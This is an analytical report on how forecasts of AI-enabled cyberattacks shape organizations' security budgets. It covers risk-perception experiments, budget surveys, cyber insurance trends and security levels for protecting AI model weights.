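Even when a forecast gives separate odds for protected and unprotected hospital groups, the person who sets the budget may not treat an 8 percent chance as twice as bad as a 4 percent one. Psychologists and economists have studied such judgments since the 1970s, mostly by selling people insurance or asking what they would pay to avoid a loss. Someone who cares only about average results would pay up to $2.50 to avoid a 5 percent chance of losing $50. People's actual answers depart from this rule in fairly regular ways, especially when the probability is small.

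### Paying nothing or far too much

In a series of laboratory studies, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977, *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Standard theory predicts the opposite when the expected losses are equal. For example, a 25 percent chance of losing $40 and a 0.1 percent chance of losing $10,000 both have an expected loss of $10, but a cautious person should be more willing to insure against the second, because $10,000 is much harder to do without.

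Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations. People may mind each further dollar of loss less than the one before, so that losing $10,000 feels much less than 250 times as bad as losing $40. Or they may have a *threshold of concern*, a probability below which they don't protect themselves at all. The result may also depend on how the experimenter words the probability. Theil varied it in a later experiment and got contrasting results.

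In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), people bid real money over many rounds for insurance against a $4 loss, whose probability ranged from 1 to 90 percent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent, where some people bid nothing and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. When McClelland and colleagues raised the loss to $40, bids split in a similar way, even after 50 rounds of practice. People probably learn little from practice about a risk this small, since someone who faces a 1 percent chance 50 times has a 61 percent chance of never suffering the loss.

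An average can hide such a split. If nine people bid nothing for insurance worth 4 cents and the tenth bids 40 cents, the average bid is 4 cents, even though all ten people misjudged the insurance's value.

Ignoring a small risk is sometimes reasonable. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people skip good insurance because it takes time or money to find out how likely a rare event is. Suppose a board thinks there is a 1-in-10 chance that a new threat justifies a defense, and that if it does, the defense would save the company £200,000 more than it cost. Investigating the threat is worth £20,000 on average, so the board should not pay consultants £30,000 to do it. An agency like the NCSC could investigate once and publish the answer for thousands of companies.

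### What security professionals would pay

In *Experimental Elicitation of Risk Behaviour amongst Information Security Professionals* (2015), Mersinas, Hartig and colleagues asked 54 security professionals, who averaged nine years in the industry, and 58 students for the most they would pay to avoid various losses. The table gives the average answers for three chances of losing $50. In the last column, the professionals knew only a range for the probability and a range for the loss, though the expected loss was the same.

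| Chance of losing $50 | Expected loss | Students | Professionals | Professionals, given only ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.50 | $7.72 | $7.59 | $8.52 |
| 15% | $7.50 | $11.28 | $9.81 | $13.61 |
| 50% | $25.00 | $23.97 | $21.52 | $24.20 |

Both groups would pay about three times the expected loss to avoid the 5 percent risk, but at 50 percent the professionals would pay less than the expected loss. Psychologists call this pattern *probability weighting*. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. If every dollar lost hurts equally, the weight someone gives a probability is:

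weight = most the person would pay to avoid the loss ÷ size of the loss

The professionals gave a 5 percent chance a weight of 15 percent, a 15 percent chance a weight of 20 percent, and a 50 percent chance a weight of 43 percent. So if a forecaster raised an estimate from 5 to 15 percent, the expected loss would triple, but they would pay only 29 percent more to avoid it.

Participants could win up to $10, but the prize depended on a different set of questions, so these answers cost them nothing. The average for the 5 percent risk may also hide the fact that some people would pay nothing, as in McClelland and colleagues' experiment.

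The finding that people overpay when the probability is 5 percent seems to contradict Slovic and colleagues, whose participants neglected unlikely losses. The two findings are consistent if people ignore risks below some threshold, give too much weight to risks above it, and differ in where their thresholds lie. *Rediscovering Risk* similarly argues that the weighting curve is a poor guide to behavior when probabilities are near zero.

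The same forecast can then lead to neglect or to overspending. The figures for the water company imply a 4 percent chance of a successful attack within three years, and an expected loss of £2 million. A board that ignores risks below 5 percent would pay nothing to remove this one, while a board that tripled small probabilities, as the professionals did, would pay about £6 million. Both boards have read the forecast correctly, and a more accurate one would not bring their spending closer together unless it raised the probability above the first board's threshold.

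Most security spending reduces a risk without eliminating it, and people seem to undervalue partial protection. *Probabilistic Insurance* describes surveys about a policy with a 1 percent chance of not paying out. Someone willing to pay £1,000 for full cover should, by ordinary reasoning, pay about £990 for this policy, but people wanted more than 20 percent off. A board that shared this dislike of partial protection would underfund a program that halves the chance of a breach, and might overpay a vendor that promised to prevent breaches altogether.

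In several studies cited in *Exaggerated Risk*, people also chose more cautiously when a decision was described as insurance than when it was described as a gamble with the same numbers. A security chief might therefore get more money by describing the spending as insurance against an AI attack than as an investment with a 4 percent chance of proving useful.

### Risks that people read about and risks they live with

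In 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned the odds by sampling its outcomes. Those who read the odds gave more weight to rare outcomes, partly because a small sample often contains no rare outcomes. If a gamble has a 10 percent chance of a bad outcome, someone who samples it seven times has a 48 percent chance of never seeing that outcome.

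The water company's managers are in a similar position. A 4 percent risk over three years is about 1.4 percent a year, and at that rate the company has an 87 percent chance of getting through a decade without a successful attack. If it does, the managers will be weighing a warning about AI, which is a description, against their own experience of ten years without a successful attack. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, a paper about global warming, Weber (2006) adds that feelings and associations influence people's sense of a risk at least as much as analysis does.

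Feelings can also push spending up. Sunstein and Zeckhauser, in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, describe *probability neglect*, in which people focus on how terrible an outcome would be and pay little attention to its odds. They warn that this reaction can increase the danger, as when a frightened traveler drives instead of flying. A company could similarly increase its risk if it disconnected its network monitoring software because of a frightening story about AI.

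### When the odds are vague

The professionals' payments also show *ambiguity aversion*, the preference for known odds that Ellsberg illustrated with his urns. When they were given only ranges, they would pay 12 percent more to avoid the 5 percent risk, 39 percent more to avoid the 15 percent risk and 12 percent more to avoid the 50 percent risk. The students were less consistent: ranges raised their payment for the smallest risk to $12.76 but lowered it for the largest to $21.74.

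*Representing Attitudes Towards Ambiguity in Hilbert Space* (2019) summarizes experiments on medical, business and financial decisions. People tend to fear vague odds when a loss is unlikely, because the true chance may be higher than they think, and to prefer vague odds when a loss is likely, because the true chance may be lower. One business experiment set a benchmark return of 16 percent and offered a choice between a project with a 60 percent chance of a loss and one whose chance of a loss was somewhere between 40 and 80 percent. A manager who hopes the true chance is below 60 percent picks the second project.

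That manager would face much the same choice if two experts said 40 and 80 percent. If the pattern holds for security, disagreement among forecasters would raise spending against threats that seem unlikely and lower it against threats that seem almost certain. Maxmin expected utility predicts only the increase. The security professionals showed no sign of the decrease, at least for probabilities up to 50 percent.

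One explanation for ambiguity aversion is that people expect others to judge their choice, so they pick the option that is easiest to justify. Security chiefs have to defend their budgets to a board, and Mersinas and colleagues expected this to make them more averse to vague odds than someone choosing in private.

### Running a simulated company

*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) tested decisions closer to real budgeting. Players ran an imaginary company for five simulated years and could put up to 5 percent of its IT budget into each of prevention, detection and recovery. Protection took time to build, the company suffered five attacks, and the player with the highest total profit won. Players who invested early earned less at first but did much better once the attacks began. The attacks came at random in the second version of the game, but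 at fixed times in the first, so players could learn the schedule by starting again.

The players were 38 professionals with an average of 15 years in IT or security and 29 master's students with no such experience. The two groups' best scores did not differ significantly in either version. Jalali concludes that experienced people understand delays no better than beginners, but with samples this small, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The students also fitted in more attempts (a median of 12, against about 9), which gave them more chances at a high score.

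Professionals who played more often got higher best scores, and Jalali takes this as a sign that they were learning to invest early. This is weak evidence, because the best of twelve attempts will usually beat the best of six by luck alone. The correlation was also at least as strong among the students, though not statistically significant. Still, 15 years in the job did not give anyone an obvious advantage in allowing for lead times.

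### When a rival is watching

An AI developer that spends time and money on safety also has to think about competitors. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online to play as companies racing in pairs. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more. The leader at the end won 100 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. The chance was proportionally lower for a winner who had chosen it in only some rounds.

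Players took the unsafe option equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although a winner who always took it would keep the winnings 40 percent of the time at the lower risk and 10 percent at the higher. The risk people accepted in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. In the main analysis, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that a player would make one next.

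The rules of the game gave players a good reason to copy each other, so this behavior is not necessarily probability neglect. The table shows a player's average score over nine rounds, which is the average length of a game.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 59 | 5 |
| Play unsafe, 60% maximum risk | 49 | 27 |
| Play unsafe, 90% maximum risk | 12 | 7 |

Of these two strategies, matching the rival earns more at either level of risk. But the players were not entirely rational. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that at 90 percent risk they should at least have opened with a safe move. The finding about rivals also came from an analysis the researchers had not planned. In the experiment, the risk fell only on the player who took it, whereas a developer that neglects security puts many other people at risk. This difference would probably make a developer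 even less responsive to a stated probability, unless regulators or customers made it pay for the harm.

### Dates for AI and support for spending

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied the stated date or probability of an AI attack and then measured support for security spending. The closest experiment concerns jobs. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told three groups of Americans that AI would replace workers in a wide range of professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. According to their abstract, reprinted in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job losses or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or retraining.

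With 2,440 participants, about 610 in each group, the experiment had roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations, so a large effect of the date on these policies is unlikely. Oddly, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found that date more believable (UC Merced, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, 2025). They ran the survey in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. People who have since watched AI write most of a company's software might respond differently. An attack on the water supply might also frighten people who feel secure in their jobs.

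A personal story had a much larger effect. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives after some event. In one experiment, 894 Americans either used the system to write about their lives after a cyberattack on satellites, read an expert's account of a similar attack, or used the system to write about something unrelated. Those who wrote about the attack gave satellite security a higher spending priority than those who read the expert's account. The difference was 0.51 standard deviations, so the average writer gave it a higher priority than about 70 percent of the readers did. In a similar experiment on science funding, with 1,007 participants, writing a personal story raised support by only 0.16 standard deviations compared with reading an expert-written story, and the effect was not statistically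 significant compared with unrelated writing.

Ashkinaze and colleagues did not vary how likely the attack was. Their method might have raised support just as much for a threat a hundred times less likely, so it could help a government that is neglecting a real danger, but the government couldn't use it to decide how much to spend. Participants also gave up nothing when they moved a slider toward more spending.

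Other recent work also doesn't measure security spending. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after the event. The survey asked how large people thought the existential risk from AI was and how high a priority reducing it should be, but not how much to spend on that. A trial from June 2026, registered as *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, lists AI regulation and redistribution among its outcomes but not security.

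### From the laboratory to the boardroom

In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, an insurance experiment with large sums at stake, many people would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts, so small stakes don't seem to explain the split over rare losses. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay and the rest offered more. Training in security may not make much difference. The professionals in Mersinas and colleagues' study were closer than the students to the expected loss in 11 of 12 cases, but for the plain 5 percent risk the two groups differed by only 13 cents. A later version of the study, *Are information security professionals expected value maximizers?* (2016), concludes that the professionals do not minimize expected losses.

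Unlike these participants, boards and governments decide in groups, spend other people's money and have staff who can do the multiplication. No experiment here has tested the effect of these differences. Multiplying 4 percent by £50 million in a spreadsheet does not overweight the 4 percent, but the inputs could still be biased if a nervous adviser rounds 4 percent up to 10 or a calm one leaves the threat out.

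Overpaying is also a worse mistake for an organization that faces many small risks. Someone who pays $7.59 once to avoid an expected loss of $2.50 spends about $5 extra for some peace of mind. A company that does the same for a hundred independent risks spends $759 to avoid expected losses totaling $250, and will almost certainly end up poorer than if it had accepted the risks.

I would expect the threshold of concern to carry over best, because a busy board has to leave most threats off its agenda.

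### Making a small probability usable

Stating a risk over a longer period can lift it over the threshold. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident probabilities and seat belt usage*, argued that drivers neglected their seat belts because they thought about one trip at a time. A 1-in-4-million chance of death per trip would worry nobody, but it would add up to 1 percent over 40,000 trips. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, suggest that the same approach could work for flood insurance if sellers state the chance of a flood over many years instead of one.

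If the water company's risk stays at 1.4 percent a year, it is 4 percent over three years and 13 percent over ten. All three figures describe the same danger, but a board with a 5 percent threshold would act only on the last. The ten-year figure is fair for pump controllers that will last ten years. It would be misleading for a one-year monitoring contract, because the board would be comparing ten years of risk with one year of protection.

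Comparisons help people tell one small probability from another. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) gave people the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant and found that they could judge which plants were safer only with fairly rich context. Kunreuther and colleagues recommend describing other situations at known points on the probability scale, so that people can draw on their own feelings about those risks. The water company's engineers already plan for floods, so its board could place a 1.4 percent yearly risk between a 1-in-50-year flood and a 1-in-100-year one. The comparison would also help keep an alarmed board from overspending, since it has presumably never spent three times the expected damage on protection against a flood of that size.

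## What organizations did with their budgets

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability, which Epoch AI later confirmed only in part. If forecasts shape security spending, the budgets boards approved after this warning should differ from those they approved before it.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders first. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) lists eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company also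 predicted that others would soon have similar models.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. If about 50 organizations shared the credits equally, each would receive about $2 million. The journalist David Jones (2026) reports in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* that companies with more than $10 billion in revenue typically spend over $30 million a year on security. The credits were therefore a modest addition for the largest partners, and they would not appear in any partner's security budget, because Anthropic was paying for them.

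In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the slow part of the work was checking, reporting and repairing them. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027. A water company that responded in June with an 18-month program would finish in December 2027, at least six months too late.

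### Surveys that disagree

Several organizations ask security chiefs about their budgets every year. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* summarizes 2025 figures from RH-ISAC, a group through which retailers and hotels share information about threats. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) presents a survey that the consulting firm ran with GLG, a network of paid experts. Hinton's *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (2026) gives the latest results from IANS, a research and advisory firm, and its partner, the recruiter Artico Search. The largest survey is PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026). The table also includes a survey from the IT services company Cognizant, *Cybersecurity's new AI baseline* (2026).

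| Survey | Respondents | Date | Question | Result | Sponsor's business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RH-ISAC | Security chiefs in retail and hospitality | Data for 2025 | Security spending as a share of revenue | 0.75%, up from 0.57% | Membership group |
| BCG and GLG | 302 security leaders | March 2026 | Yearly change in spending | Up 12% in 2025 | Consulting, expert interviews |
| IANS and Artico | 500 US security executives | Published September 2026 | Change in this year's budget | Average up 5%, median zero, 55% flat or cut | Security advice, recruiting |
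| PwC | 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries | May to July 2026 | Expected change in budget | 84% of security and finance leaders expect an increase, up from 78% | Consulting, auditing |
| Cognizant | 201 US security leaders | Published October 2026 | Change over the past year | 97% had an increase | IT services |

This table can support the claim that security spending is booming or that it has stalled, partly because it mixes plans with outcomes. PwC asked leaders what budgets they expected, while IANS asked what they received. Within the IANS survey, 64 percent expected a bigger budget in 2027, but only 45 percent had received one in 2026. Security chiefs ask for money before finance departments decide, so their expectations are probably too high.

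The share of companies that raised their budgets is also a poor measure of how much budgets grew. A company that adds 1 percent counts the same in PwC's 84 percent as one that doubles its budget. An average can mislead too, because it does not show how the increases were distributed. If 45 percent of the companies in the IANS survey raised their budgets, 10 percent cut them, and the average still rose by 5 percent, the companies with increases must have averaged more than 11 percent, while the typical company's budget did not grow.

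Neither of these points explains the gap between IANS and Cognizant, because both asked American security leaders about the past year. One found increases at 45 percent of companies and the other at 97 percent. Two surveys of plans from early 2026 differ almost as much. In February, *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) reported a survey, commissioned by the security software company Exabeam, in which 74 percent of large organizations expected their security budgets to grow by at least 10 percent. In March, the research company ETR (2026) put the share planning such increases at 26 percent, down from 40 percent in 2024. A company that sells security products benefits from a finding that everyone else is buying, and it may also draw its respondents from people who already buy a lot. Such surveys are therefore weak evidence for a board that wants to know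 what similar companies spend.

The independent figures have problems too. By RH-ISAC's numbers, security spending as a share of revenue rose by nearly a third in a single year, yet Help Net Security describes the growth as gradual. Different companies probably answered in the two years. BCG found that spending grew by 12 percent in 2025, when security leaders had expected 7 percent. That comparison has the same weakness if different people gave the forecast and reported the outcome. IANS measured growth of only 4 percent for that year.

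### Old money and new money

Many companies seem to have raised spending on AI security while keeping their total security budgets roughly flat. A company could do this by dropping a £500,000 firewall contract and spending the money on monitoring its AI agents. In the RH-ISAC survey, a large share of organizations reported that AI projects had no meaningful effect on total security spending, and others paid for them by moving money from elsewhere. McKinsey's *AI agents raise cybersecurity stakes* projects that budgets will grow by only about 2.5 percent a year for three years, while the share that goes to products built on AI agents more than triples to 15 percent. In IT Brew's *What senior cybersecurity execs are considering for 2027 budgets*, a security director at the software company UiPath said that budgets "don't necessarily grow" and that teams must find the money by spending less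 on other tools.

In the IANS results, 69 percent of respondents named AI among their priorities for new money, but the new budget category for AI accounts for only 3 percent of spending. The 3 percent figure is probably too low, because 38 percent of organizations pay for AI security out of IT, data or innovation budgets, which a survey of security budgets would not cover.

Price increases from existing suppliers also use up some of the new money. Steve Martano of Artico Search warns in IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) that higher renewal prices can quickly erode a flat budget. Software makes up 35 percent of the average budget in the 2026 survey. If its price rose by 8 percent, a company would need a 2.8 percent larger budget to buy the same protection, more than half of the average budget increase.

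A flat security budget is weak evidence that a board ignored the warning, because the board may have moved money from slow defenses to fast ones. But the companies in these surveys moved money toward AI for several reasons, including to secure AI systems they had bought.

### Did the warning change anything?

Most of the spending figures for 2026 are too early to show whether organizations reacted to Mythos. Many companies approve a calendar-year budget the previous autumn, so they had set their 2026 budgets months before Anthropic's announcement. BCG's August article mentions AI models that find thousands of vulnerabilities, but its survey respondents had answered in March, so their plans cannot have been a reaction to Mythos.

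In IANS surveys, the share of companies that raised their security budgets was 78 percent in 2022, 62 percent in 2024, 47 percent in 2025 and 45 percent in 2026. With about 500 respondents a year, the 2-point drop in 2026 could easily be due to chance, and the true change could be anything from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 4. The share did not visibly jump in 2026, though there was little time for it to do so.

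PwC's survey is better timed, because its second round began a few weeks after the announcement. The survey ran from May to July in both years, according to CRN India's *AI and cloud security emerge as the top cybersecurity investment priority*. The share of security and finance leaders who expected larger budgets rose by six points, which is consistent with the warning having a modest effect on plans.

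Between the two rounds, however, an attack also stopped Jaguar Land Rover's factories, freely available AI models got better at hacking, and companies gave more work to AI agents. When PwC asked what influenced spending priorities, 51 percent chose data protection and trust, 46 percent chose attacks that use AI, and 45 percent chose the security of their own AI systems. These answers don't separate the effect of Mythos from the effect of everything else, and the survey measured expectations, not money spent.

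The effect of the news is hard to isolate because every company heard it in the same week, leaving no comparison group that missed it. Comparing Glasswing participants with other organizations would not solve this, because Anthropic chose participants for the importance of their software, and they probably had unusual budgets already. A fairer test would compare companies that approved their yearly budgets in March 2026 with similar companies that approved theirs in May. Surveys could allow this by recording the date of each board's decision. Even then, an increase in May would not prove that boards respond to forecasts, since Mythos also demonstrated what AI could already do.

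### What budgets follow

IANS explains differences in budget growth mainly by who owns the company and how well it is doing, neither of which has to do with AI. Security budgets grew by an average of 14 percent at companies backed by venture capital, 10 percent at those owned by private equity, and 1 percent at government bodies and nonprofits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 71 percent of venture-backed companies raised their security budgets, against 52 percent of publicly listed ones. Some of this difference may reflect ordinary growth, since venture-backed companies tend to grow quickly and a company with more staff has more accounts and laptops to protect.

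Cuts follow the company's finances even more clearly. Of the security chiefs whose budgets shrank, 78 percent blamed company-wide cost-cutting. Average budget growth had already halved from 8 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2025, while AI was getting better at hacking. Hildreth (2025), in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*, attributes the slowdown to volatile markets, uncertain tariffs, inflation and interest rates. A better forecast would not have given a public hospital or a struggling retailer more money to spend.

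Regulation can lead organizations to spend on security when no forecast would. BCG names growing compliance requirements and AI as main reasons that budgets keep rising. A security chief can also justify spending more easily with a rule than with a probability, because the board can see the penalty for ignoring the rule.

The effect of breaches on security budgets is harder to assess. Only 3 percent of the security chiefs with growing budgets cited a major breach in their industry as a reason. This is surprising if companies mostly react to past attacks, but the question was about other companies' breaches, and a company's own breach may matter much more, as it did for Target. None of these surveys measures that effect. To do so, researchers would have to follow the same companies before and after a breach and compare them with similar companies that were not breached. They would also have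 to separate spending on new protection from the cost of cleaning up, since a company that pays for lawyers and emergency consultants may report higher security spending without being any safer.

Forecasts may have had some influence that the surveys don't show. Among companies with growing budgets, 48 percent cited increased business or operational risk, which could include a board's worry about Mythos or the risks of opening a new online shop.

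### Advice to double the budget

After the Mythos announcement, Bain & Company, a consulting firm, wrote that many companies would need to increase security spending by up to two times current levels or more. In Bain's 2025 survey, most companies were planning increases of about 10 percent a year. At that rate a budget doubles in a little over seven years. At the 5 percent growth that IANS measured, it doubles in about 14 years.

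Like Murphy and Stone, Bain argues that AI has made neglected systems worth attacking, which could justify a large increase. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the best budget would double from $2 million to $4 million if the expected loss rose from $8 million to $18 million. But Bain doesn't estimate how much expected losses have risen or how much the extra spending would reduce them. It bases the figure on its experience with clients, and its article ends by offering to help companies define and carry out the work. "Up to two times or more" also fits an increase of any size, so a board can't check it against its own numbers. Bain's specific advice is more useful. It puts faster updates, better control of staff accounts and isolated industrial networks ahead of any new AI product, and those measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

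In August, Axios' *AI cyber threats give security leaders decision fatigue* described security leaders at major companies who had larger budgets and their boards' support but could not decide what to buy. They were choosing among tools that simulate attacks, tools that look for vulnerabilities, hired testers, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Some were still working out what counted as an AI risk. Most of the people Axios quoted work for security vendors, who want customers to decide faster, and the article does not give the number of companies affected. Its account is consistent with the IANS survey if these leaders were among the minority who received large budget increases.

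Indecision causes delays that a budget survey can't measure. If the hospital group spends four months choosing a product and six months installing it, its lead time is ten months, however much money it has. Waiting can be sensible when a company is about to learn which product works, but here new models kept appearing, and each gave security teams more to study. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3.ai, told Axios that companies could start with detection, repairs and plans for responding to an attack. A board can fund those without knowing which AI model will be strongest in 2027.

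### What insurers charged

Cyber insurance kept getting cheaper after the Mythos announcement, even though insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk and so should include a forecast of it in their prices. The worldwide index of cyber insurance prices from Marsh, a large insurance broker, fell by 7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4 Percent in Q4 2025* (2026), and by 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to ECO's *Preços dos seguros comerciais no mundo caem 5% no terceiro trimestre* (2026). In October, Sellers observed in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (2026) that insurers' prices did not yet reflect the warnings of Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorganChase.

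The smaller fall in cyber insurance prices could be an early sign of concern about AI. Overall commercial insurance prices fell faster over the same period, with the decline growing from 4 to 5 percent, so something specific to cyber insurance was probably slowing its decline. But losses were already rising before Mythos. *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) reports that American insurers' losses rose from 48.7 to 53 percent of premiums in 2025. Claims rose by 20 percent and the number of policies by 33 percent, so claims per policy fell by about 10 percent. Premiums per policy fell roughly twice as fast, which suggests that competition reduced insurers' margins more than hackers did that year.

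According to S&P Global, insurers raised prices sharply in 2020 and 2021 in response to more ransomware claims, and prices have been falling since the third quarter of 2023. This suggests that insurers react mainly to losses they have already paid, so a low premium in 2026 is poor evidence that the risk in 2028 will be low. Insurers can wait for losses because most policies last a year and they can charge more at the next renewal, but the water company can't replace its pump controllers that quickly.

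The losses may have begun. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*. Marsh attributes a significant number of them to AI. The increase is too large to be random variation in independent attacks, but the comparison covers only two fortnights, one widely exploited vulnerability can cause many incidents at once, and Marsh earns money by arranging insurance. If premiums rise in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether insurers were responding to the forecasts or to claims they had already received.

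Insurers have changed their terms faster than their prices. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* explains that they have few past claims involving AI from which to calculate a premium. Insurers can limit their exposure to losses of unknown size by capping payouts. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes standard wording, introduced in the United States in January 2026, that lets insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Leading cyber insurers have instead added explicit cover for AI, but often with a low limit. A policy that pays up to $5 million might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Some insurers also exclude failures that hit many customers at once, because thousands of linked claims could ruin them.

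These limits affect how much a company should spend on protection. Suppose the water company expects insurance to cover £20 million of its £50 million loss. It would then pay up to £300,000 for its security program, because it bears only £30 million of the loss. If the policy turns out to pay only £2 million for an attack that uses AI, the company bears £48 million, and the ceiling rises to £480,000 even though the forecast of the attack is the same.

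Insurers also influence spending by requiring certain protections. National Law Review's *The Tightening Gate* lists the common ones, including a second proof of identity at login, software that monitors every computer, tested offline backups and a written plan for responding to attacks. A company that lacks one of them may be refused cover or have a claim denied. Insurers closed about three-quarters of some 38,500 American cyber claims in 2024 without paying, and they blame weak security controls for a substantial share of those. A board that ignores AI forecasts may still buy offline backups this year because its insurer requires them.

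## Two defenses that take years to build

A company needs a few months to install the offline backups its insurer wants. It takes years to protect AI model weights against the most capable states, or to replace the encryption that a quantum computer could break. The work on encryption is much further along.

### Five levels of protection for model weights

The usual scale for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and for each class defined a security level (SL) as the protection needed to stop it. The table includes the budget for one operation that *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) lists for each class.

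| Level | Attackers it should stop | Budget for one operation | A protection added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | A second proof of identity at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Weights kept on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | $1 million | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
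| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading spy agencies | $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | A network with no outside connection |

Each level includes everything below it. Extra protection against one kind of theft doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. Guards at the data center, for example, can't stop someone from stealing a second copy that a researcher keeps on a badly protected server.

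The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A developer that pays for SL5 therefore can't be sure how much protection it will get.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It said that some of the work might take years and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies. It advised any developer that must improve its security by several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures for the high levels immediately, alongside the ordinary ones.

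The lower levels are quicker to reach. When RAND (2024) announced the study, it named several priorities, such as moving all copies of the weights to a few monitored systems. These measures were all feasible within a year, but few developers had taken them. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since broken SL3 down into 262 specific controls, which a developer could introduce in 6 to 12 months.

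AI may also change which attackers each level can stop. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run against AISI's hardened test network cost $168, which would fit an amateur's budget on RAND's scale, though the test favored the attacker. RAND's experts estimated what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and according to the study, some of these estimates might change substantially.

### What SL5 would involve

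The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, brings together security staff from AI developers, data center companies and government specialists. It wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029, and a developer to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

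Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They began with what nobody can add quickly, mainly buildings, chips and vetted staff. In their design, the weights sit in an enclave inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved software runs there, and a physical limit caps how much data can leave.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the enclave lets out 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who has beaten every other defense would still need 200 days to copy the whole model, which gives the developer time to notice. But the limit also restricts the developer's own work. Thiergart and colleagues concede that it may rule out training a model across several sites, unless someone finds a way to do it by carrying encrypted drives between the sites.

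The chips have to keep the weights safe even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor for this, and commercial chip designs usually don't account for physical attacks. New hardware features take years to build, so a developer that waits until it needs them will get them years late. The other defense concerns staff, who would go through interviews and continuous monitoring, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough without the government.

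The Task Force is in effect trying to create a real option. A developer that pays for the slow parts now can decide later whether to accept the restrictions on its research, which may cost it more than the equipment. The developer also needs less warning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about threefold in six months and a thousandfold in three years, so the need for SL5 is much easier to forecast six months ahead than three years ahead.

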